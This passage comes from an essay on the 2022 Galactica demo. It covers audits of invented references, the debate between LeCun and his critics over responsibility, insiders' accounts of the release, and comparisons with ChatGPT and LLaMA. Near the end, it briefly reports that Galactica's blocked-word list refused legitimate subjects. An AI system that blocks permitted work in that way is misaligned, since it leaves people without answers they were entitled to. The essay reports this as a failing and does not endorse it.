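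The Lancet audit found about one fake in 24,000 references, far fewer than Zhao and colleagues' biomedical rate of about one in 370. Part of the gap arises because the audit's total includes 2023, when fakes were rarer. The audit also skipped references without an identifier such as a PubMed number, and Practical Neurology notes that the auditors estimated how many of the references they flagged were fake but not how many fakes they missed, so the audit's rate is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' method catches more fakes but cannot identify which references are fake, and anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate its estimate.

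Counts of invented references have also risen at computing conferences, where researchers use these tools heavily. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed fakes rose from 3 to 17 in a year at SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education.

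Existing checks stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. In biology preprints that were later published in journals, they found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version.

Black was therefore right that fakes would enter the literature and that reviewers would not keep them out. He was also right about misplaced credit. Zhao and colleagues find that when an invented reference names a real researcher, that person tends to have many more publications than those named in comparable real references.

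His account of how the fakes would spread has weaker support. Google Scholar does list a growing number of non-existent works because papers have cited them, as he described. But when Topaz and colleagues gave models the published passages that had cited a fake, the models almost never repeated it and made up a different one instead. Most of the growth probably comes from newly invented references that authors didn't check.

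"An era of deep scientific fakes" also seems too strong for what researchers have measured. Even by the higher estimate, more than 99% of references on arXiv are free of this problem, and the affected papers mostly contain a few fakes among many real references. The Lancet audit could not determine what caused the fakes it found, and some might be deliberate fraud. In October 2026 arXiv limited how many papers each person may submit, but that is evidence of how much people are submitting rather than of fabrication.

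A reference list can mislead even when every paper in it exists. Zhao and colleagues believe that citing real papers for claims they do not make is a more common problem than inventing papers, and much harder to detect. A program can quickly check whether a title exists, but somebody has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim.

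## Who answers for a public demo

The dispute over Galactica was largely about who should check what a language model writes. Yann LeCun thought this was the responsibility of the people using the demo. His critics thought Meta should have checked more and promised less before releasing the demo to the public.

### The misuse defence

When the demo closed, LeCun tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". He also shared a message telling Gary Marcus that people like him had got a useful demo removed. Andrew Gelman replied in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* that Meta, not Marcus, had removed the demo, and that one of the biggest companies in the world could have decided otherwise.

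LeCun made his fullest case in the comments under that post. He wrote that Galactica was a research project, not a product, and that people should think of it as a "super predictive keyboard" that suggests what a scientist is likely to type next, whether a sentence, reference, table or formula. He thought it fair to criticize a tool for doing its job badly or taking too long to learn. But he argued that prompting Galactica with the benefits of antisemitism and then announcing that it would destroy society was like calling for a ban on kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them.

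This argument has some merit. Tristan Greene got a paper recommending crushed glass because he asked for one, and anyone who published it would deserve much of the blame. Another commenter rightly objected that the makers of a tool share responsibility for its uses, though few people would assign a knife-maker a large share.

Michael Black and Ernest Davis, however, weren't misusing Galactica. They asked ordinary scientific questions and got false answers, and a tool's maker is responsible when it fails in ordinary use. The misuse LeCun cited in his comments was the antisemitism and the crushed glass, not tests like Black's. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter whose writer had also tried the demo, LeCun did tell Davis that Galactica wasn't meant for the quick trials people were posting. Davis answered that if its creators didn't want people to submit titles for wiki articles,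 "the demo on the home page should not invite them to".

The keyboard description points to a use that the critics hardly tested. A researcher halfway through a sentence about her own results gives the model much more context than a title alone. The team's main citation test was close to this, and the largest model supplied the right paper a little over a third of the time. So Galactica might have worked decently as a keyboard. But the demo Meta put online turned titles into articles, and LeCun's launch tweet had promised a whole paper. Gelman told him that he had understood the tweet that way.

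LeCun's complaint is also hard to reconcile with his account of the demo's purpose. He wrote that Meta had put the demo online so that people could "try it out, find weaknesses, and give feedback". Gelman asked what abusing the model could mean when the public had been asked to find its weaknesses, and got no clear answer.

Meta could also point to its warnings. The Algorithmic Bridge credited the team with listing Galactica's limitations but thought the list couldn't make up for exaggerated claims elsewhere. It counted 34 uses of the word "reasoning" in the paper, and compared the team to aircraft engineers who build a good plane and say it can reach the Moon. Meta had also promoted Galactica to students, and a warning couldn't have helped them much because many couldn't have spotted the errors.

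The argument was still going in August 2024. *Who killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024) reports that LeCun told Black, "YOU killed it", and that Black said the same back. Black's reason was the launch tweet, whose claims he had taken literally and tested. He expected LeCun to reply that Galactica was only a demo, and asked whether the public sees the difference "when it comes from Meta, has a slick website, and is heavily hyped". He called Meta's decision to leave the weights available to researchers a good one, because it made Galactica a research prototype again. His objection, then, was mainly to how Meta had presented the model.

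LeCun also said in that exchange that language models had not harmed scientific publishing and had probably helped it. Counts of invented references since then make the claim of no harm hard to defend, although journals have survived.

### Ng's letter

Andrew Ng (2022), a machine-learning researcher best known for his online courses, took a position between the two camps in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, a letter to his newsletter's readers written the week after the launch. He supported the Galactica researchers, admired the technical work and praised them for withdrawing the demo quickly. He also asked critics to be less vitriolic towards people who were doing their best.

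But Ng would have preferred Meta to assess the model more thoroughly before opening the demo. Nobody yet had a reliable way to weigh Galactica's likely benefits against its likely harms, he wrote, and informed people disagreed widely about both. LeCun had pointed out that the feared misuse of language models largely hadn't happened. Ng accepted that the benefits might be exciting but also saw a risk of large-scale fakery. He suggested limited-access trials in which outsiders would test whether the product was useful, while the developers looked for ways to reduce harm and documented their thinking.

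A trial like that would probably have caught the main problem. Critical posts appeared within hours of the launch, so a few dozen specialists asking about their own subjects in private would have found the same false answers. They couldn't have fixed the model, but Meta would have known not to advertise it as a way to generate papers, and could have offered the keyboard LeCun later described. It's less clear that the specialists would have thought to ask for papers on eating glass.

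### Accounts from inside Meta

Ross Taylor explained the release in the November 2023 comment that Willison reproduced. He wrote that his team of eight, about a tenth the size of other language-model teams, was overstretched and "lost situational awareness" when it released a base model without checks. The team knew what the criticisms would be, he said, but overlooked the obvious because of its workload. They had assumed people would take the model in good faith if they shared it "warts and all", with four disclaimers about hallucination on the demo.

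The team also hoped to learn what scientists would ask a language model, and to use those queries to help tune it to follow instructions. Taylor complained that journalists had instead queried it outside its domain, then added, "But yes we should have known better." The complaint fits Greene, but Black and Davis gave the team the real questions from working scientists that it had hoped to collect.

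In an interview the following year, Taylor made the release sound more deliberate. He told Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that the team wanted to be first. OpenAI had perhaps 200 people and language models were its whole business, while Meta didn't treat them as a company priority. The team thought a demo might be premature but would quickly bring in a lot of prompts. They knew that people might not be ready for it, "especially with the Meta branding", and decided to take the risk. Taylor still thought the criticism was overblown and that the launch could have succeeded with better luck, but he conceded that they had probably taken far more risk than they should have.

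He also disclosed that the team had raised the demo's temperature to 0.7 because the prose read better, although this made the citations less accurate. Temperature controls how a program picks from the model's possible next tokens. At zero, it always takes the most likely one. At a temperature *T* above zero, it picks at random, with each token's chance proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/*T*.

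Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 can make a citation much less likely to be right. Suppose a title has ten words, and at each one the model gives the right word a probability of 90% and a single wrong word 10%. At temperature zero, the title comes out right every time. At 0.7, the program picks each right word about 96% of the time, so it gets all ten right only about 65% of the time. In principle, the demo could have used a lower temperature between the citation tokens and kept 0.7 for everything else. Taylor blamed this setting for the belief that citations from a language model don't work. That seems only partly fair, since his team's tests had already found many invented titles for obscure papers.

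Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat in November 2023 that Galactica had been "absolutely a research project" with a low-key release. People had suddenly expected a product that would write their papers, she said, which was "not the intent". She said the gap between what people expected and what the research could do "was too big", and that Meta had probably misjudged those expectations. Meta had released Galactica without a responsible use guide, she added, and had since learned to provide one.

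This is hard to reconcile with Taylor's account. He told Lambert that the team had "immediate product integrations" in mind and had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor that many scientists use, to provide a "co-pilot for writing papers". Pineau may have meant only that Meta never intended Galactica to write papers by itself, since a co-pilot assists an author. But in that case, people who expected a product for writing papers had understood the plan fairly well.

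Pineau also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because it was trained on scientific literature. LeCun had made a similar claim about ChatGPT in January 2023, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*. Neither report gives any data. The published results offer some indirect support, since Galactica recalled equations better than GPT-3 and did slightly better than OPT on TruthfulQA. But neither test counts invented papers, and the Galactica paper doesn't compare how often Galactica and other language models invent them. The demo's temperature setting would also have raised the rate above whatever it was in testing. Pineau's claim could be true of scientific questions in general, but nobody has shown that it was true of the references people complained about.

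The insiders also disagree about why the demo came down. LeCun said the team was distraught at the reaction and decided on its own to take the demo down for its members' mental health, without involvement from management or public relations. Pineau said Meta did it so that people wouldn't be misled into using the model. Taylor told Lambert that the true reasons would astonish people, but that he wasn't sure he could discuss them. LeCun's and Pineau's explanations are compatible, and Taylor's claim can't be checked. If LeCun is right that eight exhausted people could close the demo on their own authority, they may well have opened it in much the same way. The lack of an outside check would then be more Meta's failing than theirs.

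### Why ChatGPT stayed online

OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days after Galactica closed. ChatGPT also produced fluent, confident falsehoods, but within two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Better warnings can't explain the different outcome. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI acknowledged the weakness in its launch announcement and called it "challenging" to fix, but Galactica had carried a warning under every result.

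OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further with human feedback, so it followed requests and declined some harmful ones. Galactica was much clumsier to use. Lambert recalled that it would write a good poem about a sad goldfish only if the user formatted the request as a document heading. ChatGPT's training would have blocked many of Greene's prompts, but it wouldn't have stopped the false answers that Black got. Taylor doubted that the same training would have saved Galactica, and credited ChatGPT's success more to its chat interface.

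The same error rate would also have looked much worse in Galactica than in OpenAI's chatbot, because the two had different users and uses. Meta offered a science model to scientists, who tested it on science and could see at once when it failed at its advertised job. OpenAI offered a general chatbot to everyone. People who wanted a poem or a polite email got something useful, and people who asked about an unfamiliar subject often couldn't tell when the answer was wrong.

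LeCun attributed the difference largely to perception. In January 2023 he blamed Galactica's reception on "anti-Meta prejudice". By the end of that year he had told Forbes that people are really impressed by such a tool "if it doesn't come from a big tech company", a remark Nolan quotes in *ChatGPT was treated like the 'second coming of the messiah'*. Taylor largely agreed, and thought the language-model revolution was never going to start at Meta, given its reputation, when people still associated the company with the 2016 American election.

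Ng agreed in his letter that a more trusted or less famous company would have had more leeway. He gave the example of Stability AI, which had released the image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and faced little criticism. But he argued that it's reasonable to hold a big company to a higher standard, because its record matters and it can push a new product to far more people.

It is hard to say how much perception mattered, because the two releases differed in many other ways. Meta's earlier chatbot, BlenderBot 3, is a slightly closer comparison because it also got bad press. But according to Fortune (2023), its answers were at times incoherent, offensive and conspiratorial, which would have hurt any company's chatbot. User feedback was another difference. LeCun said that if ChatGPT was now better than Galactica, it was because OpenAI had spent two months collecting feedback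 from millions of users and paying people to label it. Meta gave up the chance to do the same when it closed its demo.

### LLaMA's application form

Meta released its next language model, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. This time Meta offered no public demo, and researchers had to apply for the weights. Meta granted access case by case to people in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. When someone asked LeCun why they had to fill in a form, he said that the last time Meta made a model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" and predicted the destruction of society.

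A week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta had copies removed from Hugging Face, but people were already sharing the files directly with one another. Meta had been able to shut down Galactica's website immediately, but it had no comparable way to withdraw LLaMA. An application form controls who gets the first copies of a model, but not who gets later ones. The form also screens applicants without testing the model, so it isn't the kind of trial Ng had proposed.

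Meta then moved back towards openness. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for anyone to use, including commercially if they accepted its usage policy, and this time it included versions tuned for chat. LeCun told Forbes that Mark Zuckerberg had made the decision after a "big internal debate". Taylor, who worked on the Llama models, thought they succeeded because Meta let OpenAI go first and then followed with something open, the strategy his own team had rejected.

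Lambert said in 2024 that any company putting a demo online now kept a list of blocked words. Taylor pointed out that Galactica's demo had also had one, and that it had offended people by blocking legitimate subjects.

LeCun has continued to argue that chatbots need little control before release. In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that AI for medical diagnosis or driving must pass careful tests and get government authorisation, but that chatbots don't need to because the risk of major harm is small. That distinction depends on what a system is marketed for. Galactica was not marketed as a medical tool, but it generated a paper that described crushed glass as good for readers' bones.

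*On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reproduces a speech LeCun gave at the United Nations that year, after he had left Meta. He said the dangers people cite to justify restricting access to AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, were "very widely overstated", and compared such restrictions to limiting the use of the printing press in the fifteenth century. But restricting who may own a press is different from expecting publishers to answer for what they print and how they advertise it. Black was content for researchers to keep Galactica's weights, and had asked only that Meta take a publisher's responsibility for the model's output and how it was advertised.
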